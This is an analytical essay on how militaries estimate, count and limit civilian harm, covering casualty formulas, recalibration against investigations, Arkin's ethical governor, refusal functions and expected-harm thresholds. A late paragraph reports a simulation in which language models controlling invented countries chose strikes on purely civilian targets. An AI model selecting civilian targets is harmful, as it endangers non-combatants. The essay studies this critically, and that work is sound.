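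casualty estimate = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The casualty factor is either 1 or 0.25, depending mainly on how exposed the people are. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hazard area covers 2,000 square feet of an apartment building, the staff's table lists five people per 1,000 square feet at night, and the factor is 0.25. The result is 2 × 5 × 0.25, or 2.5. The analyst adds up the results for all the buildings and rounds up the total, here to 3. If the table listed two people per 1,000 square feet in the daytime, the estimate would be 1. Under a ceiling of two, the manual's rules would have restricted the strike to daytime.

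Each command fills in the population table for its own region, using local customs and the intelligence it has, so the table can miss families the war has displaced.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge other omissions. The method assumes that weapons work as designed, and it ignores secondary explosions and unknown passers-by. Many guns and rockets fired directly from vehicles and aircraft need no estimate. When time is short, an aircrew or an observer on the ground may give the estimate verbally, which the manual calls a "degraded mode". Even a "low" result leaves some risk, because at the first three levels the hazard area ends where an unprotected person standing in the open has just under a 10 percent chance of a serious wound.

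The calculation also leaves out misidentification. The manual's first question is whether the staff have positively identified the target, and the 2015 edition reworded it to show that answering it is not primarily the estimating analyst's job. If the staff wrongly answer "yes", the estimate omits the people under attack because the staff have counted them as the target. Yet according to a footnote in the manual, most incidents result from misidentification, and an earlier edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), has almost the same note. A force could therefore make excellent estimates and still not foresee most of the harm it causes.

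### A hundred forecasts

Suppose staff forecast 0.1 civilian deaths for each of 100 strikes, or 10 deaths in all. The strikes kill 60 civilians, but investigators find only 30 of them. The forecasts were six times too low, but if the army corrects them using the investigators' count, it will only multiply future ones by three. The corrected forecasts will still be half what they should be, and the army will believe it has fixed the problem.

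Thirty deaths against a forecast of 10 might also be bad luck, because in practice civilians die in groups. Three strikes like the one in Kabul, which killed ten people, would account for the whole total even if the other 97 harmed nobody. If each death were independent of the others, a toll that high would be almost impossible. Analysts should therefore compare both the number of deaths and the number of harmful strikes with the forecasts, and look at far more than 100 strikes before drawing conclusions from a modest error.

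The published US method is badly suited to even this simple check. Because it rounds up, an estimate of 0.1 becomes 1, and 100 such estimates add up to 100. Compared with the 30 deaths found, the forecasts would look more than three times too high. Rounding up is sensible when only checking whether a strike exceeds the ceiling, but it makes the record useless for correcting the model. Strikes that pass at the first four levels get no number. The estimate also combines deaths and injuries, so it shouldn't be compared with a count of deaths alone. A buyer of estimating software should require it to store an unrounded figure for every strike, with deaths and injuries kept separate.

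Over hundreds of strikes, the method's overestimates and underestimates should roughly cancel out. If they don't, the method is biased. The Joint Chiefs might object to this test, since they say in the 2009 edition of the manual that the method "does not predict the actual outcome" of using a weapon. That is fair for a single strike, but a bias across many strikes would still affect commanders' decisions, because they use the estimates to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

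CNA found that nobody refines these models with actual results, but the Pentagon maintains that it routinely updates the method with analysis of weapons and strikes, according to Defense Daily. Both claims could be partly true, because strike analysis may have improved the figures for blast and fragments without changing the population table, which determines the estimate of how many people are in a building. The Pentagon could settle the matter by publishing old forecasts next to what investigators later found.

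Commanders would also benefit from recalibration. According to one argument quoted in Defense Daily, it would remove false concerns about civilian casualties where estimates run too high and correct the error where they run too low. Newer models need the same test. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations*, propose software for estimating the civilian harm from attacks on an enemy's AI systems, but they demonstrate it on one invented case, which can't show whether its forecasts are right.

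### Two counts for Yemen

Correcting a forecast of civilian deaths requires a count of actual deaths, and sources can disagree on that count. The United States bombed the Houthis in Yemen from March to May 2025. According to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026), the Pentagon told Congress that three of the strikes killed 153 civilians and injured 243, with five deaths near Sanaa, 80 near Ras Isa port and 68 near Saada. Airwars had reported that at least 258 civilians may have been killed. Washington would have met a goal of fewer than 200 civilian deaths by the Pentagon's count but not by Airwars' count.

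The counts could differ by 105 without either side being dishonest. The Pentagon reported deaths it thought more likely than not and was still assessing 15 other incidents, while Airwars counted people who *may* have died. But the military visited no sites and interviewed nobody. It relied on US intelligence, imagery and public reporting, and images taken from above often cannot show who was under a roof when it fell. The Pentagon's 153 is best read as a minimum that will probably rise, though it is hard to say whether it would reach 258 after a proper investigation.

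Counts also depend on who qualifies as a civilian. The Pentagon's total for 2025 excludes about 120 casualties of US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Trump administration says it is attacking drug traffickers from terrorist organisations, while some legal experts regard the strikes as illegal killings. The Pentagon told Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, that after a strike it would class people who provide support services to an armed group as non-combatants unless they belong to the group or take a direct part in hostilities. A protection goal needs a definition like this in writing before the first strike, so that whoever reviews the footage cannot meet the goal by reclassifying the dead.

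### When nobody looks

Leaving false reports aside, recorded harm equals actual harm multiplied by the share that somebody finds. An army can reduce recorded harm by killing fewer civilians or by finding fewer of the dead, and the second is much easier. If investigators find a quarter of the 60 deaths in the example above instead of half, recorded deaths fall from 30 to 15, but civilians are no safer. Ending site visits or laying off the people who look into reports can have this effect even without a cover-up, so the recent cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff could have it too, whatever their purpose.

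The same weakness can lead software to favour strikes in places where harm goes unreported. Developers might train a program to rank proposed strikes by their risk to civilians, using past strikes and labelling every strike without a report of harm as harmless. Investigators might hear about eight of every ten deaths in a town with a hospital and local journalists, but only two of every ten in a remote village without a phone signal. If strikes in both places kill equally many people, the village will look four times safer. Commanders who follow the ranking will then prefer to strike where fewer deaths are reported, and recorded harm will fall even if actual harm rises. The developers could avoid much of this by labelling a strike "unknown" until someone has investigated it.

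Measuring civilian harm requires funding an investigative body that is independent of the commanders whose strikes it reviews. It should investigate the reported strikes and a random sample of those that drew no complaint. If it found civilian harm in five out of 100 sampled strikes, and the force had carried out 2,000 strikes that drew no complaint, the best estimate would be about 100 unreported harmful strikes.

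A second list of the dead also makes it possible to estimate how many deaths are missing from both. Suppose the army has 30 names, the independent body has 40, and 20 names are on both lists. The independent body found two thirds of the people on the army's list. If it also found two thirds of all the dead, its 40 names imply a total of 60, so 10 deaths are on neither list. This method, called capture-recapture, works only if being on one list does not make a person more likely to be on the other. The Pentagon used public reporting for Yemen, and outside monitors presumably did too, so both would tend to find the same well-publicised deaths and the estimate would be too low.

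Outsiders can't do all of this alone. They may be able to interview survivors, but the military has the footage, the forecasts and the number of strikes, which is needed to calculate a harm rate. Even the military may not have organised this information. Margulies cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that the US armed forces lacked structures for monitoring trends in civilian harm. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises a similar concern about Britain, where the Ministry of Defence is planning autonomous targeting but fails to record civilian harm.

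A government buying a targeting system could require it to log every strike with its forecast and footage, and commit to giving independent investigators access. The government should start counting civilian casualties well before the system enters service, or it will have nothing to compare the first year with.

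## Civilian protection as a fixed limit

A protection goal covers a whole campaign, so it doesn't rule out any particular attack. A force that had harmed nobody all month could bomb a marked hospital, kill ten patients and still meet a goal of fewer than 20 civilian deaths. Some designers therefore want weapons that block certain attacks however valuable the target is. Their proposals differ mainly in how much the software has to recognise before it can block an attack.

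### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed one of the most detailed designs with US Army funding. He called it an ethical governor, after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) place it between the part of an armed robot that chooses actions and the parts that carry them out.

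The process starts when the robot's controller proposes an attack. The governor turns sensor data, maps and mission orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is near a medical facility". It compares these with two sets of encoded rules. Prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement. One prohibition applies whenever the software has identified a target and that target is close to a cultural landmark. The robot may fire only if the proposed attack passes four tests in order:

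1. The evidence identifies the target with enough certainty.
2. No prohibition applies.
3. At least one obligation applies, meaning that the mission's rules require an attack on this kind of target.
4. The software can find a way to attack that keeps the expected civilian harm acceptable for a target of that importance.

If a test fails, the robot holds fire. If a prohibition is the reason, the commander learns which one. If the identification is too uncertain, the robot could move to get a better view, as the helicopter crew in Afghanistan did.

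Under the third test, the robot does not attack even a lawful target unless a rule requires it to. However, only the prohibitions are fixed limits. The fourth test weighs harm against military advantage, and the prototype's placeholder settings allowed even high collateral damage for the most important targets.

### Two keys to fire, one to stop

*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how people could overrule the governor. An operator who thinks the robot is about to make a mistake can stop it immediately. To make it fire after the governor has refused, two people must enter separate codes, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The screen lists the prohibitions they would violate, and the operator must tick off each one. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities.

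Arkin and his colleagues were unsure whether the override to fire should exist, and thought it might be wise to leave it out so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Without the override, nobody could force the robot to attack a hospital it had recognised, but the robot could still err by firing if, for example, it mistook a wedding for a gathering of fighters.

The override logic also has a flaw. It reverses whatever the governor has decided, so the same signal means "stop" when the governor permits an attack and "fire" when it refuses. Suppose an operator sees a child and overrides a permission to fire. If the governor then detects a hospital and withdraws its permission, the published logic, taken literally, would let the robot fire. The two-key check should prevent this in a finished system, but a stop command that always means "stop" would be safer.

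### What the simulations showed

*An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin's (2009) final report to the US Army Research Office, lists demonstrations that all used MissionLab, his group's own software for planning and simulating robot missions. In one, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral, inside a zone where it had permission to attack. The controller proposed an attack, but the governor applied the rule about cultural landmarks, and the drone held fire. The scenario is loosely based on a 2006 case in which American forces declined to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. In another simulation, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor approved an attack that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

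These tests show that the logic can work when its inputs are right. The researchers assumed that the robot could identify targets accurately, which they conceded was then "beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". They had also settled some legal questions in advance. The rule's explanatory text protects cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art and science. They counted a cemetery as such property and banned attacks near it as well as on it. Somebody also had to decide what distance counted as near. Another programmer could have written a rule from the same text that let the drone fire.

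Arkin's group also built part of a "responsibility advisor", which shows operators the rules for a mission before they accept responsibility for it. In the feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the software displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group did not test whether such advice makes anyone more likely to follow the law, leaving that for later experiments.

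Another component tightens the limits after a mistake. If an attack does more harm than the governor forecast, the system adds points to a running total that the researchers call "guilt", though they don't claim that the robot feels any. As the total rises, the robot loses access to its weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it loses all of them until people have reviewed the mission. In the group's example, the governor forecasts no harm, but a bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. Before scaling, the deaths add 2 points, the wrong casualty forecast adds 50 and the wrong damage forecast adds 25.

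The researchers chose these weights arbitrarily, for illustration, but with weights like these a robot could foresee and cause many deaths before it lost a weapon. The mechanism also works only if somebody finds the victims. In the simulation, ground troops reported the two deaths, but if nobody had looked, the robot might have kept its bombs.

### A weapon that can only refuse

Jai Galliott and Jason Scholz, two Australian defence researchers, think software should attempt much less. In their proposal for "minimally-just" AI, people choose the target through the normal process. The weapon can only abort the attack, which it does if it detects something protected in the target area that the planners did not expect. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz 2018) proposes that the weapon recognise protected symbols, protected locations and signs of surrender. *AI in Weapons*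 (Scholz and Galliott), an earlier conference version, adds that it might recognise people who are out of the fight, and describes the tasks as ranging from easy to more difficult. Recognising that a wounded man has stopped fighting is much harder than checking a list of coordinates, which requires no image recognition.

The weapon would in effect disobey an order. In a survey that Arkin's group completed in 2007, 59 percent of participants thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated young man with a positive attitude to robots, so the figure may not reflect public opinion.

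Arkin's robot attacks only after a positive identification, so it should hold fire if the image is blurred. A minimally-just missile would go ahead, because it carries out an attack that people have already ordered unless it recognises a reason not to. The function that checks for such reasons cannot select a target, so if it fails to recognise a hospital, the result is the same as without it. The main exception is a missile that aborts in flight, because it has to come down somewhere, and designers would need to make sure that place is empty.

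The word "unexpected" creates a large exception. If planners know about a hospital but believe it has lost its legal protection, they can set the weapon to expect the emblem, and the function will not stop the attack. The function therefore protects hospitals that planners don't know about, but not those they wrongly believe they may attack.

Galliott and Scholz also hope that AI could prevent accidents like a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. But a passenger train carries no protected symbol and is not on any list of fixed sites, so the weapon would have to recognise more than they propose.

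They want the legal review of new weapons to encourage such functions. Adding one to an existing weapon would require a review, because it changes how the weapon works.

The evidence from real equipment is limited. Lewis and Ilachinski mention the Australian field experiments on symbol recognition only in a footnote, and they don't describe the sensors or the conditions, or say whether the software could refuse an attack or only warn someone.

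### Turning "excessive" into a number

A common objection to encoding the laws of war is that some of their terms are too vague. Arkin's group used fairly simple logic because they thought the laws were clear enough about what they require or forbid. That assumption is reasonable for a ban on attacking hospitals, but much less so for a ban on "excessive" harm. Galliott and Scholz avoid the problem by leaving judgments about proportionality to people.

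In a 2022 workshop paper, *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers try to encode this law in a hypothetical system. Modules that may use neural networks list the possible attacks, predict the results and score them for military advantage and civilian harm. The scoring module learns from examples that people have scored. A separate set of explicit rules then removes any option that breaks a treaty, misses the commander's goals or fails a legal test. This split is meant to let people inspect the legal reasoning even if they can't follow how a neural network made its predictions.

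For proportionality, the rule is to divide the harm score by the advantage score and reject the attack if the result is above a threshold. Kwik and his colleagues do not say what the threshold should be, and the law doesn't set one. Scoring harm and advantage requires a more difficult judgment than setting the threshold. With a threshold of 1 and a harm score of 4, an attack passes if the software gives it an advantage score of 5 and fails if the score is 3. An inspector can't determine which score is right by reading the rule.

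Explicit rules make mistakes easier to find than they would be in a neural network, where an error might go unnoticed for years. A careful reader can find one in the paper's formula for Article 57(3), the duty to pick the least harmful of several similarly valuable targets. The formula selects target X if X and Y offer similar advantage and X causes less harm. Otherwise it selects Y. Suppose X has an advantage score of 10 and would harm nobody, while Y has a score of 2 and would kill five civilians. The advantages are not similar, so the formula selects Y, which is worse in both respects. If the labels were swapped, it would select the other target. This is presumably a slip, and the paper leaves formal verification to future work.

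The three designs need very different abilities:

| | Ethical governor | Minimally-just AI | Hybrid system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the proposed attack | Robot's controller | People | The system itself |
| Must tell fighters from civilians | Yes | No, but must recognise surrender | Yes |
| Must recognise protected places | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must forecast civilian harm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must score military advantage | No, it receives the target's importance | No | Yes |
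| Evidence so far | Simulations | Field trials of symbol recognition | None; a design on paper |

Minimally-just AI has the least to recognise, so it is the closest to something an army could buy, but it also leaves the most civilians unprotected.

### Ninety-five hospitals out of a hundred

Suppose staff mistakenly order attacks on 100 marked hospitals, and a refusal function detects the emblem on 95 of them and stops those attacks. If staff also mistakenly order attacks on 100 unmarked schools, the function stops none of those, so 105 of the 200 attacks go ahead. A list of protected locations would help, but only with the schools on it.

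The function can also refuse attacks it should allow. Suppose a force orders 1,000 strikes, ten of them on marked hospitals by mistake. The function stops nine or ten of those but also wrongly refuses 2 percent of the other 990, or about 20. About two-thirds of its refusals would then be wrong, and commanders would soon want to switch it off. Making it less sensitive would reduce the false refusals but let more attacks on hospitals through. A specification should therefore limit both kinds of error.

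Critics argue that any such limit is only as good as the weapon's perception. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* replies that these critics treat reliability as a simple measure that is easy to derive. That is fair, but it applies equally to a supplier who advertises a 95 percent detection rate, because the rate could be much lower at night, through smoke or with an infrared camera. A buyer needs to know the rate for the weapon's own sensor in the conditions where the force expects to use the weapon.

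### False emblems and hidden ones

Fighters could paint a red cross on an ammunition store so that the weapon refuses to attack it. Galliott and Scholz respond that this is illegal, that an army could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that surveillance could detect newly painted emblems. Once staff know that an emblem is false, they can program the weapon to account for it. These answers are convincing when there are days to plan, but less so when a target will be gone in ten minutes. The immediate effect of a false emblem is a missed attack, which is usually better for civilians than a mistaken one. The greater danger is that armies might stop trusting real emblems if false ones became common.

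Someone could also alter an emblem so that software misreads it. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz describe, researchers added marks resembling ordinary wear to a stop sign, and a neural network misread it as a 45-mph sign every time. Other researchers objected that the network had received cropped pictures. When they used software that first had to find the sign in the scene, it recognised the stop sign every time. Galliott and Scholz find this reassuring but call for more research. Both experiments used road signs and date from 2017, so they are weak evidence about whether a missile could recognise a dusty red cross on a roof.

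Galliott and Scholz propose sharing the code and training images openly. Poorer countries could then afford the function, and researchers everywhere could look for weaknesses. Hostile researchers could look too, but Galliott and Scholz expect that exposure to make the software more robust over time.

### When staff rely on the refusal

People may check less carefully if they expect the weapon to catch their mistakes. *The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020) lists complacency and the transfer of responsibility among the potential consequences of its own proposal.

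A small change in behaviour could cancel the benefit. Suppose again that staff are about to attack 100 marked hospitals and 100 unmarked schools by mistake, but now their own checks catch 90 of each. Without the function, they hit ten hospitals and ten schools. A function that detects 95 percent of marked hospitals cuts the expected total from 20 to about 10. But if the staff then relax and catch only 80 of each, 20 attacks on hospitals get past them. The function stops 19 of these but none of the 20 attacks on schools, so the force hits 21 protected sites, one more than before it had the function.

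An army should track attacks on places the function can't recognise, as well as attacks on hospitals, and investigate every refusal. If it counted only attacks on hospitals, it would call a fall from ten to one a success, even if attacks elsewhere had increased. Each justified refusal means that the staff's own checks missed a hospital. If justified refusals become more frequent while the number and type of strikes stay the same, the staff may be checking less carefully, and unmarked schools are probably in more danger too.

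## Civilian harm as a quantity to minimise

Refusal functions leave most civilians unprotected, so some designers assign a numerical penalty to civilian harm and have software compare a commander's options, such as using a different weapon, striking later or not striking at all. The software recommends the option with the best expected result. How well this protects civilians depends largely on the size of the penalty and who chose it.

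### How sure is sure enough

The simplest case is a single vehicle that is either military or civilian. Let p be the probability that it is military, V the value of a correct strike, and H the cost of hitting civilians by mistake. Over many such strikes, the force gains V in a share p of cases and loses H in the rest, so the average strike is worth

pV − (1 − p)H

Not striking is worth zero. Striking is therefore better only if pV is greater than (1 − p)H, which rearranges to

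p > H ÷ (H + V)

If H equals V, the force needs a probability above 0.5. If H is nine times V, it needs a probability above 0.9, and if H is 99 times V, above 0.99. Because only the ratio matters, someone has to decide how many correct strikes would make up for one mistaken one, but doesn't have to assign an absolute value to a life.

So far this expected-harm rule covers only misidentification. Bystanders may die even if the vehicle is military, and if C is the expected harm to them, the threshold rises to (H + C) ÷ (H + V). Once C equals V, the threshold reaches 1 and no degree of certainty justifies the strike. H should also grow with the number of people likely to be in the vehicle. The rule judges one strike at a time, so it doesn't limit how many strikes a force carries out.

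### A hundred military vehicles among ten thousand

The p in this rule is the chance that a flagged vehicle is military, which can be much lower than the accuracy a supplier advertises. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. A detector flags 90 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 civilian ones, or 1 percent. Only 90 of the 189 flagged vehicles are military, so p is 48 percent, too low to justify a strike even if H were only as large as V.

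The reason is that the base rate, the share of military vehicles among everything the detector examines, is low. If 5,000 of the 10,000 vehicles were military, the same detector would flag 4,500 of them and 50 civilian ones, and 99 percent of its flags would be right. A supplier who tests on equal numbers of each could truthfully report that figure, yet most of the detector's flags would still be wrong on a road full of commuters. For 99 percent of its flags to be right on that road after a single look, the detector could wrongly flag only about one civilian vehicle in 11,000.

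Looking twice is usually easier than building such a detector. If the second look has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent of the first, it will flag 81 of the military vehicles again but only about one of the civilian ones. The probability that a flagged vehicle is military then rises from 0.48 to 0.988, just short of 0.99. A third look would raise it well above 0.99, but the force would then have missed 27 of the 100 military vehicles.

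But mistakes are often not independent. Suppose half of the 99 civilian vehicles are farm trucks loaded with pipes, which this detector classifies as military from every angle. A second look with the same camera will flag them all again, and 50 of the 131 vehicles flagged both times will be civilian. Different evidence, such as where the truck set out from or whether it stopped at an aid office, would help more.

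The rule is also very sensitive to overconfidence, and the more a government values civilian lives, the better calibrated its software has to be. If the software gives a probability of 0.99 and the true figure is 0.95, the force makes five mistakes in 100 strikes instead of one. With H at 99 times V, 100 strikes at a true 0.99 would break even. At 0.95, the force gains 95 times V and loses 495 times V, so it would have done better never to strike. The same four-point error at a stated 0.6 would increase mistakes by only a tenth, from 40 to 44.

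### When waiting is better than either

The threshold compares striking a vehicle with doing nothing, but a force can often wait and look again. Waiting may be better even when the vehicle passes the threshold.

Suppose the probability p that a vehicle is military is 0.96, and the harm H of striking a civilian vehicle is 20 times the value V of striking a military one. The threshold for striking is 20 ÷ 21, or about 0.952, so p exceeds it, and striking now is worth 0.16V on average. Suppose also that waiting an hour would show for certain what the vehicle is, but with a 30 percent chance of losing it. The force would then strike only if the vehicle was military and still there, so waiting is worth 0.96 × 0.7, or 0.67V, on average. That is about four times the value of striking now, and waiting also removes the risk of misidentification. Software that checked only the threshold would recommend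 an immediate strike.

A designer can allow for this by replacing V in the rule with the part of V that a delay puts at risk. If e is the chance of losing the target, the force should strike now only if

p > H ÷ (H + eV)

In this example the threshold rises from 0.952 to 0.985. If waiting risks nothing, the threshold rises to 1 and the force should always wait, which fits the duty to take precautions. Real observations are rarely conclusive, so the correct threshold would usually be somewhat lower than this formula gives.

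Holding fire can also harm civilians. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, describe an invented case from their work at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Refugees are walking towards a UN compound while dozens of small drones carrying grenades fly at it. The commander uses live video to shoot down only the drones that are not above the refugees. When the video fails, she can keep firing without it, cease fire, or switch the defences to automatic. In automatic mode, they avoid shooting drones above people but are less accurate than a skilled operator.

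The paper gives no figures, but suppose the expected casualties among the refugees are these:

| Option | Refugees still far away | Refugees at the compound |
|---|---|---|
| Keep firing without video | 6 | 8 |
| Cease fire | 1 | 7 |
| Switch to automatic | 2 | 3 |

Ceasing fire is best at first, because the soldiers have armoured shelters and the refugees are out of range. Once the refugees arrive with nowhere to hide, automatic fire is best. The commander in the story switches to automatic fire because she expects the refugees soon. A system that minimises harm has to repeat the comparison as people move, because the best option could change within minutes.

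The story ends with insurgents gathering rocket artillery in the village. If the system's goals and its model of the world don't cover a new situation, Elands and colleagues want the operator to take over. They don't explain how she would know that the software had left something out.

### One threshold or many

Under the expected-harm rule, a force needs less certainty to attack a more valuable target. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt, a law professor, and Schauss, a US Army lawyer, think the law already works roughly this way. They compare the value of an attack's intended effect with the harm it would do if the target turned out to be civilian, each multiplied by its probability. If the weapon is equally likely to kill the target whether or not the target is a civilian, their inequality becomes the rule above, except that they discount V when destroying the target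 may not achieve the attack's purpose. For example, if H is nine times V, the required certainty is 0.9. If the target is an insurgent leader whose deputy would probably replace him at once, halving the value of killing him, it rises to about 0.95.

They reject a single fixed threshold because it reflects neither how armies select targets nor the balance the law tries to strike between military need and humanity. Several authorities support them. The British manual presumes that a person is a civilian only when there is "substantial doubt" about their status, and adds that this presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. ICRC guidance makes the required certainty depend on the intelligence available, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would do.

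But a threshold that falls as the target's value rises can fall too far. If V were four times H, the rule would allow an attack on someone with only a 20 percent chance of being a fighter. That is hard to reconcile with a treaty that presumes people to be civilians in case of doubt. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation is never enough, but deliberately set no number. They also discuss two rival proposals with clearer minimums. Adil Haque would always require a reasonable belief, based on evidence that clearly outweighs the contrary evidence, and would demand more for less important targets. He reasons that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. Geoffrey Corn borrows graduated standards from American search law. The lowest applies to obvious military targets, and higher ones apply to civilian buildings and to civilians who take part in the fighting.

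A sliding threshold also tempts staff to exaggerate a target's importance. Suppose H is 20, an ordinary fighter has a V of 1 and a leader has a V of 10. The force needs 95 percent certainty to attack the fighter but only 67 percent to attack the leader. An analyst who can't reach 95 percent could lower the threshold by describing the suspect as a leader. A fixed minimum would remove most of that temptation. For example, a government could require at least 95 percent certainty for any target and use the expected-harm rule only to raise that threshold. The US government adopted a strict fixed standard in 2013, when its policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields.

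### Who sets H

In many systems, a programmer effectively decides how much weight to give civilian harm. In an earlier article from TNO, Elands, Huizing and colleagues say manufacturers generally write a system's objectives into its code, where they are hard to change and few people see them. The researchers would have the legislature decide instead, using a goal function, a formula that gives each goal a weight and combines the results. The function for a self-driving car, for instance, might weigh travel time against comfort, pollution and road safety.

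For a military system, the legislature would specify the legal and ethical goals. The government and senior officers would add the mission's aims and rules of engagement, and the commander would then write a mission goal function within those limits. The software would forecast the results of each possible course of action and explain the best course to the commander, who could approve or veto it. The designers could still hard-code some absolute rules.

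Publishing the ethical goals would let courts, allies and campaigners challenge them, and a government could revise them without rebuilding the software. The TNO team also observes that militaries often measure effort, such as sorties flown or bombs dropped, instead of what they achieved. With a goal function, staff would have to state how each action is supposed to help. The team acknowledges that these claims still need validation.

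The expected-harm rule depends on the ratio of H to V, but under the proposal the legislature sets H and the commander sets V. If H is 99, a commander who sets V at 1 needs 99 percent certainty, while one who sets V at 99 needs only 50 percent. To keep control, the legislature would have to fix the ratio or cap V for each type of target. Elands and colleagues require the commander's function to comply with the legislature's, but without such a limit, that requirement does little to constrain the commander.

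The proposal would also hold anyone who intervenes against the system's plan accountable for disregarding the limits set from above. An officer who cancels a strike because she has seen a child might then have to justify her decision to the judicial authorities, while a colleague who let the strike proceed would have followed the function. A better rule would require justification only from those who override the system to use more force. Arkin's ethical governor, which let one operator stop an attack but required two to force one, came closer to this.

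The legislature would also have to decide how to treat risk. Suppose one plan will certainly kill one civilian, while another has a 1 percent chance of killing 50. The second has a lower expected death toll, 0.5 rather than 1, but software that minimises the worst case would choose the first. The article mentions both methods and leaves the choice open.

In the 2023 paper, the weights would come from values defined by a team that could include legislators, lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and campaign groups. The government would probably choose the members. Elands and colleagues concede that no institution yet exists to judge whether such a team represents everyone it should.

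The weights could also come from surveys, in which researchers ask people to choose between outcomes and infer the weights from their answers. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) used a Dutch sample to develop an ethical goal function for automated vehicles. They caution that other cultures may differ and that they presented the choices only as text. Kester also worked on the military proposal. People who answer a survey about cars are among those who might be run over, whereas the civilians most at risk from a Dutch weapon used abroad would live in another country and have no say in the weights.

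A third possibility is for software to calculate the weights itself. *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (Akay, Tolley and Abbass, 2025) proposes this for simulations with too many scenarios for people to judge one by one, and suggests that an autonomous weapon could also use the method to decide whether to fire. The method gives less weight to measures that hardly vary, so casualties count for less if they are high in every scenario. If four plans would each kill 40 civilians, casualties can't help anyone rank them, but 40 deaths may be an excellent reason to reject all four, which a method that only ranks plans can't do.

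The weights determine the result in Akay and colleagues' worked example, which compares two scenarios for using an autonomous weapon. One scores high on protecting the force's own troops and the other on proportionality. With weights calculated from the simulation alone, the first scenario ranks higher. When Akay and colleagues add an expert's prior expectations, the weight on proportionality rises from 0.46 to 0.93 and the second scenario ranks higher. They take this as a reason to include human judgement. But their formula gives a measure more weight the further the simulation's results are from what the expert expected, regardless of how much the expert cares about civilians. If the expert had predicted the proportionality figures exactly, the weight on proportionality would have fallen to zero.

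### Do numbers distort the judgement?

Some lawyers object to any design that turns proportionality into a calculation, whoever supplies the weights. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that the law relies on the judgement of a reasonable commander, which requires ethical and legal reasoning that a computation leaves out. Her main worry is that commanders who increasingly follow a system's output may exercise less judgement of their own, and approve strikes that the algorithm seems to justify but the law forbids. Because the software works so fast and on such a scale, this could increase civilian harm.

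Dorsey cites the casualty ceiling as a number that already influences these decisions. A commander who works for months under a ceiling of ten may come to see nine deaths as normal. An estimate on a screen can have a similar effect, because people tend to adjust the first figure they see instead of making their own estimate.

However, a force that refuses to state a weight may still be using one. Under the expected-harm rule, a force willing to strike at probability p is treating H as at most p ÷ (1 − p) times V. In the Airwars story, the software classed Christo as an enemy soldier because he scored seven out of ten. If seven meant a 70 percent chance, an army that attacked on that basis would be treating the harm of killing a civilian as at most 2.3 times the value of killing an enemy soldier. It is worth writing this weight down because whoever set the cut-off probably never thought of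 it that way and might be appalled to see it.

Language models can also have unstated preferences of this kind. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises between six invented countries. In each crisis, a single model controlled all six countries and could choose up to three actions for each of them in each of 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.5 strikes on purely civilian targets per crisis, compared with 0.9 for Gemini-2.5. GPT-4o fell between them and was not clearly different from either. Drinkall concludes that an army choosing between such models is also choosing how much legal and moral risk to accept. The models are now old, and none had been adapted for military use, so the results are weak evidence about any system an army would buy today. But they show that two products for the same job can differ in how readily they select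 civilian targets, even if neither specification mentions a weight for civilian harm.

The argument from unstated weights is also limited, because a weight inferred from one decision may not apply to the next, and a commander may have good reasons for the difference that the formula omits. Schmitt and Schauss are closer to Dorsey than their use of formulas suggests. They think the value of an attack's effect cannot be expressed mathematically, and they warn that applying their formulas mechanically would "badly distort" their intent.

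Much of the protection doesn't depend on V, the disputed number. If two weapons or two times of day would achieve the same military result, V is the same for both, so the software only has to estimate which would harm fewer civilians. The law already requires the attacker to prefer that option. The probability p is also less controversial than V, because investigators can later find out what share of the flagged vehicles were military, but they could not show that an advantage was worth exactly five. Software could therefore rank militarily equivalent options by expected civilian harm and report how certain the identification is, while the commander decides whether the expected harm is excessive. The army could later calculate the weights implied by a year of such decisions and ask whether it would defend them in public.

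### What the cost leaves out

Software that minimises a measure of civilian harm reduces only the harm that the measure includes. If it counts only the people a camera can see, it will rate a strike on a house with a family of six inside as less harmful than a strike on a road with three pedestrians, because the roof hides the family. Designers can reduce this problem by having the software assume that every unseen room has a typical number of occupants until somebody has checked.

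Staff can manipulate the inputs as well. During the Vietnam War, the US military used a computerised system to score government control of each hamlet, but subjective and manipulated reports made the scores unreliable. Planners who need a low harm forecast to get a strike approved would have a similar incentive to record two residents where the evidence suggests five.

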